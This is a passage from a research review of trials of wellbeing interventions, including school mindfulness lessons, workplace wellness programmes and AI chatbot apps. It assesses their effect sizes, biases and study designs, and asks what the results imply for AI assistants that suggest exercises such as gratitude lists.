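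If the gratitude trial's gain of 0.37 in positive mood faded as fast as agency did, about 0.14 would remain after four weeks. This is only an illustration, since mood and agency may fade at different rates. Part of the 0.37 may also come from demand characteristics, which are probably strongest when the questionnaire comes right after the exercise.

Older trials found longer-lasting effects. In Bolier's meta-analysis, about two-thirds of the effect on subjective wellbeing remained after three to six months, and in Seligman's trial, the gain from listing three good things lasted six months. These trials were smaller and lost many participants, but they tested a week or more of practice, and people who keep up an exercise could benefit again each time they do it. The large trials of single exercises can't rule that out. Those large trials support an AI assistant telling a user that thanking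 a friend may improve their evening, but they don't support promising benefits that last a month.

### The Global Happiness Megastudy

A much larger trial, the Global Happiness Megastudy, grew out of Folk and Dunn's findings and is in preparation. Positive News' *What's the true secret to happiness?* reports that researchers plan to assign 30,000 people to 24 cheap activities that they can do by themselves, including weight training, acts of kindness and chatting to an AI bot.

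Barnabas Szaszi, whose team wrote one of the 2022 letters on nudges, leads the project. More than 1,000 researchers from 74 countries have applied to take part and proposed over 250 interventions, according to *EKA Záró Beszámoló*, Szaszi's (2026) report on his laboratory's work. The design now focuses on eight popular strategies, with several versions of each. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Corvinus wins more than HUF 1 billion in domestic research funding* (2026) lists a new national grant for the project, which will involve tens of thousands of people in around 30 countries.

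There are no main results yet. By July 2026 the team had pilot data from three countries and planned to submit the study to *Nature* as a registered report. For a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data and agrees in principle to publish the results, even if they are disappointing.

With 30,000 people, each of the 24 activities would have about 1,200 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.11 between two activities. Within a single country, each activity would have only about 40 participants. The trial could show which activities work best on average and roughly how much their effects vary around the world, but not which one to suggest to a user in Norway.

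## Trials of wellbeing programmes in schools and workplaces

The people in those large trials had signed up, whereas an assistant may suggest a gratitude list to anyone who mentions a bad week. Schools and employers have similarly offered mindfulness lessons, courses in emotional skills and health programmes to whole year groups and workforces for years. The largest trials of these programmes found little or no benefit, and two school studies found signs that some pupils ended up worse off.

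### Mindfulness lessons in 84 secondary schools

The largest trial of mindfulness lessons for young teenagers is MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence), reported in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022). The trial randomly assigned 85 UK secondary schools either to teach mindfulness or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching, which covers subjects such as relationships and mental health. One school dropped out, leaving 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, nearly all aged 11 to 13.

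The course had ten lessons of 30 to 50 minutes, with short mindfulness exercises and class discussion. The schools' own teachers taught it after special training. They covered 83% of the curriculum, and the average pupil attended nine of the ten lessons, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain the result.

A year later, the mindfulness group's wellbeing was higher by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07. Risk of depression was higher by 0.005 and emotional and behavioural difficulties by 0.02, and neither difference was significant. Wilkie and colleagues' average for mindfulness was 0.44, but it came from adults and weaker comparison groups, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of choosing to take part. Still, MYRIAD was large enough to rule out even a quarter of that benefit for these pupils.

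The schools had volunteered (85 of 5,663 joined), but for pupils the lessons were part of the timetable. Pupils rated the course 4.7 out of 10 on average, with many scores at the extremes. Their home practice averaged 1.2 during the course and 0.8 afterwards, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (almost every day). Schools can make pupils attend a lesson but not meditate at home, and an AI assistant has even less control over what its users do.

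The lessons cost about £71 per pupil. Kuyken and colleagues estimated an 83% probability that they were cost-effective, judged by a general measure of health-related quality of life, although the gain on that measure was not statistically significant. Judged by the trial's three main outcomes, the probability was below 40%. A cheap programme can pass a cost-effectiveness test on very weak evidence, because even a tiny benefit would justify the price. Developers could easily argue in the same way that a chatbot's suggestions are cost-effective, since they cost almost nothing.

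### Signs of harm in pupils already at risk

Of the 28 secondary outcomes in MYRIAD, five were slightly worse in the mindfulness group at one or both follow-ups. Pupils reported more hyperactivity and inattention, more panic and obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and less mindfulness. Teachers reported more emotional symptoms in these pupils.

Some of this could be chance. If the lessons had no effect, the trial's roughly 60 comparisons over the two follow-ups would typically produce about three significant results, around half of them unfavourable. The trial found six, all unfavourable. But many of the outcomes overlap, so one chance difference between the groups could show up in several of them. The differences were also small, at about 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations.

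Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, then examined which pupils did worse. They classed about 27% of pupils as high-risk and the rest as low-risk, mainly using mental health scores from before the trial. A year later, high-risk pupils who had taken the lessons scored 1.47 points higher on a 60-point depression scale than high-risk pupils who had not (about d = 0.12), and their wellbeing was lower by about d = 0.09. If those figures are right, low-risk pupils who took the lessons must have scored about 0.4 points lower on the depression scale than low-risk pupils who did not, since the overall difference was close to zero.

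Montero-Marin and colleagues considered these differences too small to matter clinically, but still warned that the course might be unsuitable for pupils with mental health symptoms. They had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and acknowledged that they found no more significant results than chance would produce.

In a newer, preregistered analysis, *Adolescents' trajectories of mental health in the MYRIAD trial*, Guzman Holst, Skripkauskaite and colleagues (2025) grouped pupils by how their mental health changed over the year. Depending on the outcome, between 2% and 16% got steadily worse, and pupils who took the mindfulness lessons were no more likely to be among them. This is good evidence against serious harm to a sizeable minority, but weaker evidence against a shift of 1.47 points, which would leave most pupils in the same broad group.

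The trial's safety monitoring would not have detected these possible harms. It recorded two serious adverse events, a terminal illness and a death from natural causes, both among teachers and neither related to the lessons. The possible harms appeared only because pupils and teachers filled in questionnaires about specific symptoms and the researchers analysed vulnerable pupils separately. If a trial of an AI assistant measured only average happiness, it would miss harm of this kind.

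### A course in emotional skills in Sydney

The results were worse for WISE Teens, a course adapted from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment developed for people with borderline personality disorder. In *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) studied 1,071 pupils in four Australian schools. Eight weekly lessons on mindfulness, managing emotions, tolerating distress and getting on with other people were given to 563 pupils, while the other 508 had their usual health and physical education classes.

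Straight after the course, the WISE Teens group had more symptoms of depression (d = 0.22) and anxiety (d = 0.28) than the comparison group. According to The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools*, they also had more trouble regulating their emotions (d = 0.19) and a slightly lower quality of life (d = 0.11). Most of these gaps had closed six months later, but the WISE Teens group still reported poorer relationships with their mothers (d = 0.16) and fathers (d = 0.17).

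These averages probably reflect a minority who got much worse. *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that depression worsened markedly in 13% of the WISE Teens group and 7% of the comparison group. A trial needs nearly 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference that large, and about 11,000 per group to detect a rise from 7% to 8%. The trials that Wilkie and colleagues pooled averaged about 125 people each across all groups.

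However, the study was not randomised. To fit around timetables, each school gave the course to one year group and used another for comparison, so the groups differed in age and perhaps in other ways. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens* (2024), a US government review, gave the study its lowest rating because the study had not shown that the groups were similar at the start. The study is a reason to test such courses for harm, but it is much weaker evidence of harm than a randomised trial.

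### Why lessons might do nothing, or backfire

One explanation for harm is rumination, which means dwelling on bad feelings without resolving them. Mindfulness lessons ask pupils to notice their thoughts and feelings, including unpleasant ones. Montero-Marin and colleagues suggest that a short course may draw pupils' attention to distress without helping them enough to deal with it. They didn't measure rumination, so this is a guess. They did test whether the lessons improved mindfulness skills and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's behaviour). Pupils who improved in these did better a year later, but the lessons barely improved either.

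Low rates of practice could explain the lack of benefit. About 30% of WISE Teens pupils practised regularly, and those who practised more tended to have better outcomes, but this may be because pupils who are already coping well find it easier to practise. Montero-Marin and colleagues used random assignment to try to avoid this problem and found no link between home practice and outcomes a year later. However, so few MYRIAD pupils practised much that the result is weak evidence about the effect of regular practice.

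The courses may also not have suited their pupils. Eleven-year-olds may be too young to reflect on their own thinking as mindfulness requires, and Kuyken and colleagues wonder whether ordinary teachers are the right people to teach it. WISE Teens spent only two lessons on each set of skills, and pupils found parts of it confusing. The Mental Elf adds that homework may have overwhelmed some of them, and cautions against rejecting all lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy because of one flawed study.

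Some of these problems matter less for an assistant. Adults can ignore its suggestions, which limits both harm and benefit, whereas pupils have to sit through the lesson. But a teacher can see that a pupil is upset, while an assistant may never receive any sign that a breathing exercise it suggested made the user feel worse.

### How joining can look like benefiting

Workplace programmes are usually voluntary, so the people who join may differ from those who don't. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) set up a wellness programme at the University of Illinois. They invited 12,459 staff to join the study, and 4,834 enrolled. They offered the programme to 3,300 of these, chosen at random, and excluded the other 1,534. The programme included a health screening, a questionnaire about habits and a choice of activities such as fitness and weight-management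 classes, with paid time off and cash rewards.

After a year, the offer had no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including medical spending, sick leave, gym visits and self-reported health. Staff who received the offer were more likely to have ever had a health screening and to believe that management prioritised their health.

Most earlier research had compared employees who joined a programme with those who didn't. Jones and colleagues could make both that comparison and the randomised one. In the table, joiners are the staff who completed the screening and questionnaire, 56% of those offered the programme.

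| Groups compared | Difference in average medical spending per month |
|---|---|
| Joiners and non-joiners, in the year before the programme | $115 less for joiners |
| Joiners and non-joiners, after it began | $138 less for joiners |
| Staff offered the programme and staff not offered it, first year | $11 more for those offered it, not significant |
| Staff offered the programme and staff not offered it, over a longer period of up to 30 months | $75 less for those offered it, not significant |

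Before the programme existed, the people who later joined it were already spending much less than those who didn't, and were more likely to use the campus gym and enter running events. Anyone who saw only the second row would mistake this existing difference in spending for a large saving from the programme.

People who ignored the offer dilute the randomised comparison. If the offer does nothing for them, then

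effect on joiners = effect of the offer / share who joined.

For the first year, that gives $11 / 0.56, or about $19 more per month. Using a more precise version of this calculation, Jones and colleagues ruled out with 99% confidence the saving implied by comparing joiners with non-joiners. The longer-run estimate is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile saving, and it shrinks to $40 after adjusting for differences between the groups.

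Statistical adjustment did not make the comparison of joiners with non-joiners reliable. According to Advisory Board (2018), Molitor said that an observational study of the same staff could have found lower medical spending, more exercise and fewer departures, even after controlling for many differences between the groups. A developer that compares users who accept a suggestion with those who ignore it faces the same problem, because people with the energy to start a new habit may already be doing better.

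Selection only partly explains the favourable results of earlier studies. The Illinois results were also incompatible with 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials, and Jones and colleagues suggest publication bias as a possible explanation.

In a second paper on the trial, *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs*, Reif, Chan and colleagues followed staff for two years. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, explains in its summary, *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, that staff came to believe their weight, blood pressure and cholesterol were healthier, but measurements showed no improvement. This mismatch matters for wellbeing research because researchers have no such measurements for checking reports of life satisfaction.

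### Warehouse clubs and British offices

*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) randomised whole workplaces to avoid bias from employees choosing whether to join. BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retailer, introduced a wellness programme at 20 of 160 sites, and the study compared all staff at those sites with staff at other sites. The comparison therefore also captured the effects of any change in workplace culture. After 18 months, the study found no effect on medical spending or employment outcomes.

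The first results might have come too soon to show an effect, so the researchers continued for three years, by which time 25 sites had the programme. According to BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021), more employees at those sites reported healthy behaviour, but measured health, medical spending, absence and job performance did not improve significantly. Only 35% of eligible staff took part in any of the programme, according to J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health*, so the average could hide a modest benefit for participants.

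*Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to study programmes much closer to what an assistant offers, including mindfulness, relaxation classes, resilience training and wellbeing apps. Workers who took part were no better off on a range of wellbeing measures than those who didn't.

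This was a single survey with no random assignment, and selection could bias the result in either direction. If participants were already happier than their colleagues, as the Illinois participants were already healthier, the programmes may have done harm. But people often take a stress-management class because they are stressed, in which case the programmes may have helped them catch up with their colleagues. Fleming is also concerned that programmes for individuals leave working conditions unchanged. A gratitude list has the same limitation for a user whose manager caused their bad week.

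### Replies from programme defenders

Jim Pshock, who runs the wellness company Bravo Wellness, said in KFF Health News's *Workplace Wellness Programs Barely Move The Needle, Study Finds* that the rewards at BJ's may have been too small. He said payments under $400 mostly reward people for things they would have done anyway. In Illinois, a $100 reward raised the share of staff who came for a screening from 47% to 59%, but doubling it to $200 added only four points. Larger payments might still change harder habits. If Pshock is right, an assistant that pays nothing would probably change very little.

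An editorial published with the BJ's trial argued that broad programmes may lack intensity and focus. It suggested that employers concentrate on workers at higher risk, or on behaviours where change would bring larger benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). An assistant could target its suggestions this way, since users often tell it when they are struggling. But in MYRIAD, struggling pupils were the ones who seemed to do worse with a light programme, and Montero-Marin and colleagues concluded that they needed more intensive help. Sending gratitude lists only to unhappy users would improve the targeting without providing that help.

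## Trials of AI apps built to raise wellbeing

School and workplace programmes give everyone much the same material, and many people never practise it. Developers of wellbeing apps hope a chatbot can do better by picking an exercise to suit the user's mood, talking them through it and reminding them to come back. In trials, people who receive such an app tend to report feeling somewhat better than people who receive nothing. But in the few trials where the comparison group got a website, a scripted bot or ordinary ChatGPT, the app had little or no detectable advantage.

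### The Flourish app

Flourish leads users through a loop of mood check-in, conversation, suggested activity and rewards. Its chatbot, Sunnie, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini during the trial. Sunnie encourages users to savour a good event or thank someone for it, and after a bad one it might help them reframe a thought or calm down. Some activities, such as "three good things", take place in the chat, while others, such as a breathing exercise with music, need no AI. A weekly AI-written report summarises the user's moods, and users can opt in to daily reminders.

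Cachia and colleagues tested the app in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a community college in California. Students completed surveys for course credit at the start and after two, four and six weeks. Just over 70% completed the last one. The table shows how average scores changed over the six weeks. The fourth column divides the difference between the two groups' changes by the standard deviation at the start, and a positive number means the app group fared better. The p-values come from the trial's own test of whether the groups diverged over time.

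| Outcome (range of scale) | Change with the app | Change on the waitlist | Difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | 0.26 | .020 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | 0.25 | .037 |
| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | 0.21 | .036 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | 0.19 | .032 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0.17 | .040 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | 0.15 | .030 |
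| Closeness to the university (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.14 | .072 |
| Negative mood (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0.01 | .933 |

The trial's best-known result, d = 0.33 for positive mood, is the gap between the groups at week six. The students with the app were already slightly happier at the start, and subtracting that lead reduces the effect to about 0.26. Most of the gap opened because the waitlist group's mood fell during the term. The mood of students with the app barely changed, so it would be misleading to say that they became happier. Cachia and colleagues call this buffering, which is plausible in a term that includes midterm exams.

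The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest that the students had few symptoms to begin with, and that 5 to 20 minutes a week may be too little to affect those symptoms.

### Six results just below the threshold

All six significant p-values in the table lie between .020 and .040. Only about 15% of a trial's significant results should fall between .02 and .05 if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 60% if there is no effect. This suggests that the effects were small for a trial of this size, or that some did not exist.

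As in MYRIAD, the outcomes also overlap, so one chance difference could have made several of them significant at once. The overlap makes the cluster of p-values less suspicious, but it also makes six significant results much weaker evidence than six separate trials would be.

The trial measured 12 outcomes, including depression, anxiety, stress and confidence about academic work. The simplest correction for testing this many outcomes divides the usual significance threshold of .05 by 12, giving about .004. None of the six results meets that threshold. The direct comparison of positive mood at week six meets it (p = .002), but does not adjust for the app group's higher positive mood at the start. Cachia and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when they checked whether some students benefited more than others, but not in the main results.

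The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance, published their data and code, and reported their null results, so there is no sign that they hid failures. The evidence that the app supports positive mood is reasonable, but it is weak for each of the other five benefits until another trial finds the same benefit.

### Company ties and the missing active control

Two of the six authors, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, work for Flourish Science, the company that makes the app, and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The paper discloses these ties and adds that the authors without them led recruitment and data collection. This guards against bias in the data better than bias in the study's design. The company's staff had an interest in an easy comparison, and a waitlist is the easiest one for an app to beat.

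Cachia and colleagues say they chose the waitlist to measure improvement over what students already have. They concede that this leaves other explanations open, but cite students' own accounts as evidence of a real benefit. When asked what using the app was like, 58% volunteered that their wellbeing had improved. Some credited a particular feature, with 22% naming the chatbot, 8% the activities and 1% the weekly report.

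These accounts show many students liked the app, but do little to answer the objection. People in comparison groups often improve too, as the adults with depression did after their lesson about trout, and they might also credit whatever the researchers gave them. The students who mentioned the chatbot could not know how they would have felt with a paper diary. Cachia and colleagues call for trials with active comparisons, usage data and transcripts.

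The usage figures need similar care. The researchers report that students used the app on 3.49 days a week and interpret this as a sign of its intrinsic appeal. But their figures for each fortnight add up to about 16 days over the six weeks, or 2.6 a week, and only 43% of students kept up the requested two days a week throughout. All these figures are self-reported because the researchers did not collect usage data from the app, to protect students' privacy. The trial ended at six weeks, so it cannot show whether students kept using Flourish once nobody was asking them to.

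### When the comparison group gets something too

*An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran et al., 2024) compared a chatbot called Zenny with free wellness websites. The researchers recruited 1,345 American adults, mostly through Facebook advertisements. Zenny messaged people on WhatsApp every day for a month and offered 40 modules on topics such as relaxation, goals and relationships. Zenny followed a decision tree and did not use a language model. The comparison group got links to three sets of online resources on similar topics.

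After about a month, wellbeing had risen by d = 0.26 in the Zenny group and 0.24 in the website group, and flourishing had risen by 0.19 and 0.18. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and the trial was large enough that Zenny is unlikely to have raised wellbeing by more than about 0.15 over the website. The trial cannot show whether both options helped or whether people who click on an advertisement for a wellbeing study tend to feel better a month later anyway.

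Only 375 of the 949 people assigned to Zenny used it in the first 30 days, and only 42% of all participants completed the final survey. People who talked to Zenny on more days gained more wellbeing, which Foran and colleagues interpret as a reason to increase engagement. But this comparison was not randomised, so it has the same weakness as comparing joiners with non-joiners in Illinois.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 147 adults to one of three groups. The first group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an AI app built around solution-focused therapy, in which the user describes a problem and then looks for a small step that would improve it. The second had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

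Compared with the third group, depression scores fell by d = 0.47 with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Wellbeing rose by 0.12 and 0.20, but neither gain was significant. ChatMind did not clearly beat ChatGPT on any outcome, though the confidence interval for depression was wide enough to include an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind or 0.39 for ChatGPT. More people finished all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and followed a stricter format. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey.

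Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, but researchers without ties to the company analysed the data. The conflict of interest is less of a worry in the comparison with ChatGPT, which did not favour the company's product. The trial gives developers little reason to assume that a therapeutic script makes a chatbot more helpful. It is also only weak evidence that everyday use of ChatGPT helps, because the researchers told people to talk to it as if it were a therapist, three times a week for at least ten minutes.

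In the best-known clinical trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) compared Therabot, a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment, with a waitlist. This comparison can show that patients do better with the chatbot than without it, which matters when many of them cannot get a therapist. Like the Flourish trial, however, it cannot show whether the treatment techniques, the language model or regular attention helped them. Patients also have more symptoms to relieve than healthy students, so success with Therabot would be weak evidence that an app helps people who are basically well.

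### The same bot with and without a language model

Other researchers have isolated the AI's contribution by giving everyone a chatbot and varying whether it uses a language model. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), 81 people kept a food diary for seven weeks while a chatbot commented on their diet. One group's chatbot sent fixed messages. The second group's used a language model to reword those messages, and the third group's also offered AI counselling about problems such as stress eating.

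Before the trial, raters had preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals. In the trial, the AI features had no significant effect on mood and made almost no difference to diet. One of 18 dietary comparisons was significant, which is about what chance would produce. People with the counselling feature used the bot on more days, but the bot also prompted them every Friday to try the feature.

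With 26 to 28 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. The language model had only 8 billion parameters. The counselling feature had no access to users' food diaries, and some people found its advice generic. A current assistant would probably write better advice, but the trial shows that readers' preference for a message does not reliably predict whether it will change anyone's diet or mood.

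*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with Woebot, a chatbot that offers gratitude journalling and exercises for challenging negative thoughts. For two weeks, 160 adults used either a scripted version or one with generative AI. The AI version interpreted users' problems more accurately (98% against 69%), but both groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar sense of a bond with Woebot. All the authors worked for Woebot's maker, and the trial did not measure wellbeing.

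*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the effects of a chatbot's parts. The preregistered experiment asked 543 people in Britain to choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and plan how to act on it. Each person used one of five bots. Independent raters scored how specific the goals were and how good the plans were, both from 0 to 4. Participants rated their own intention to act.

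| Version of the chatbot | Specificity of goal | Quality of plan | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form with two questions | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Scripted step-by-step guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and AI suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Guidance, AI suggestions and AI feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Scripted guidance, which needs no AI, accounted for about half of the improvement in plans. AI feedback added most of the rest, while AI suggestions added nothing to guidance alone. This counts against the gratitude-list nudge, which is an AI suggestion. However, the feedback had an advantage because the bot would not move on until a goal had a deadline and a measurable outcome, and the raters scored goals on exactly those two features.

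People who used the full AI version also reported weaker intentions to act than those who filled in the plain form, by about half a standard deviation. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that a detailed plan makes the effort more obvious, or that people felt less ownership of a goal a chatbot had helped them write. They add that lower commitment may be more realistic. The experiment ended after the conversation and a questionnaire, so nobody knows which group went on to do more. If weaker intentions lead to less action, a developer could improve users' plans and still reduce the number who follow them.

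Schimpf and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Liu and colleagues, who found that positive psychology exercises worked better when a chatbot asked questions and responded to the answers. This is some evidence that conversation can make such exercises more effective, at least in the short term.

### What the pooled trials show

Few meta-analyses of chatbots focus on wellbeing, and most pool trials that measured depression or anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026), a review of reviews, describes a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 people that found a short-term gain in wellbeing of g = 0.27. The search for trials ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the reviewers rated 13 of the trials at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Kuta and colleagues cite one review that found short-term gains in wellbeing and another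 that found none.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers trials with university students, and its results differed greatly by comparison group. Chatbots reduced depression by g = 0.41 and anxiety by 0.44 compared with waitlists and other light comparisons. Two trials instead compared MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot, with ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns what people type into questions. MYLO did slightly worse on both outcomes, by 0.17 and 0.19, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the light comparisons and very low for the comparisons with other chatbots.

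Saboor, Medina and Marciano (2024), in *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions*, likewise found that digital positive psychology exercises for young people had larger effects against waitlists than against other digital activities. A recent review of chatbots for adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026), found no such pattern. Chatbots reduced depression with an effect size of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, and trials at low risk of bias had the largest effects, at 0.78. None of these differences was significant, but the review is a reason not to assume that every chatbot's benefit disappears in a better trial. Chatbots that deliver an established treatment to people with symptoms may well have more robust effects than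 general wellbeing apps.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials with 6,314 people and found an average reduction in distress of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in similar future settings, runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so a developer cannot infer from the average that a new chatbot will help. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) reports a similarly wide prediction interval, from a large benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58.

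Publication bias may inflate these averages too. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults and found a benefit of 0.35. Egger's test showed a small-study effect (P = .01), but trim and fill found no missing trials and left the estimate almost unchanged. This is only mildly reassuring, because trim and fill works poorly when true effects vary a lot.

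There is little evidence on whether the effects last. Shao and colleagues excluded follow-up results from their pooled estimates, and Foran and colleagues note that most chatbot trials with active controls found short-term effects but no lasting ones. These averages mostly reflect results measured at the end of programmes that lasted a few weeks.

### Separating the exercise, the AI and the attention

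Flourish gives users exercises, a language model to talk to, and regular attention through check-ins, reminders and rewards. Any of these could have caused the difference in mood. The cause matters a great deal for general-purpose assistants, because an assistant that suggests a gratitude list in one reply provides the exercise without most of the attention. If the daily check-ins caused the difference, the trial offers almost no support for making that suggestion.

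The table shows what different comparisons could reveal.

| Comparison | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Full app and a waitlist | Exercises, AI, attention and expectation |
| Chatbot on neutral topics and a waitlist | AI conversation, attention and expectation |
| Gratitude list and neutral writing task, with the same reminders | The exercise |
| AI bot and scripted bot, with the same exercises and reminders | The language model |
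| Full app and ChatGPT, with equal time on each | The app's special design |

Researchers can answer two of these questions at once with a factorial trial, which varies two things independently. Half of the participants would do a gratitude exercise and half a neutral writing task. Within each half, some would do it with an AI and others on a fixed web page, and everyone would get the same reminders and spend the same amount of time. The trial would show the average effect of the exercise and the average effect of the AI. It would also show whether the AI makes the exercise itself work better, which is

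(exercise with AI − exercise on a page) − (neutral task with AI − neutral task on a page).

If the AI improves mood equally with both tasks, this is zero, and the AI probably helps by providing company rather than by teaching gratitude. A fifth group on a waitlist would show how much the reminders and attention contribute. The groups would also need to expect similar benefits, since people may expect more from an AI than from a web page.

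Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Flourish trial. If the 0.26 gain in positive mood came equally from the exercises, the AI and the attention, each would contribute about 0.09. Detecting an effect that small takes about 2,000 people on each side of the comparison. A factorial trial could measure the effects of the exercises and the AI with about 4,000 people in total, because every participant contributes to both estimates. It would need about 16,000 to detect an equally small extra boost from combining them.

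Some trials already include useful comparison groups. Shao and colleagues list a Japanese trial with both a chat-only group and a waitlist, and a Chinese trial that compared a therapy chatbot with an e-book and a general chatbot. But reviewers often discard the comparisons that would isolate the AI's effect. Shao and colleagues used only the waitlist comparison from the Japanese trial in their pooled estimates, and Zhang and colleagues excluded any trial whose control group used a chatbot. That rule excluded the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one of the few to test whether a more responsive chatbot makes a positive psychology exercise work better.

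## Trials of general chatbots used for advice and company

Most people who talk to ChatGPT about their problems do so without a wellbeing app or a researcher's instructions to treat it as a therapist. Several teams have run trials closer to this ordinary use, in which people ask a chatbot for advice or simply talk to it. Participants tend to enjoy the conversations and often say they act on the advice. But no trial has shown that the chatbot made people better off weeks later, and in the largest one participants became lonelier.

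### Advice that people say they follow

The most informative trial of advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population, and each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. Among the eight groups, GPT-4o's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, and included personal information such as the participant's age and questionnaire answers. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

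By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. That figure is less striking because 59.5% of the hobby group said the same. GPT-4o had no instructions to advise people about their hobbies but still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange. Some people may have said they followed advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, which would inflate both figures.

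Of the three changes to the instructions, only personal information clearly affected whether people followed the advice, raising the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers months of a user's conversations might have more influence.

More than 60% of people reported following advice even when the stakes were high, and the share was 62% among those with the most severe problems. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on AI less when the stakes are higher, so developers should provide safeguards instead of trusting users to be careful.

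### No gain over a chat about hobbies

The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on subjects from mood and anxiety to sleep and social life, into one score. Each number in the table is the difference between two groups in how much that score changed from its level before the conversation, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A positive number means the first group in the row did better.

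| Groups compared | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice and hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice and hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Personalised and non-personalised advice | – | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| People who followed personal advice and people who didn't | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
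| People who followed hobby advice and people who didn't | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Luettgau and colleagues describe the first result as a temporary drop in wellbeing caused by personal advice, but they also report a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. The gap therefore does not show that discussing a problem made anyone feel worse than before. The gap had closed by the follow-up, when the interval extended to an advantage of only about 0.04 for personal advice.

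People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the advice may not be the reason. Nearly half of the difference had appeared right after the conversation, before anyone could have acted on the advice. In the hobby group, about three quarters of it had. Being ready to make a change may have led people both to feel better and to follow the advice, much as healthier staff were more likely to join the wellness programme in Illinois.

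The evidence that personalisation helps is more trustworthy because it comes from a randomised comparison, but the benefit is unlikely to be due to more people following advice. Personalisation raised the share who followed it by only about 4 percentage points. To produce an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations on their own, these extra people would each have had to gain about 1.2 standard deviations, which is implausible. Either the personalised conversations themselves helped more, or chance exaggerated the difference.

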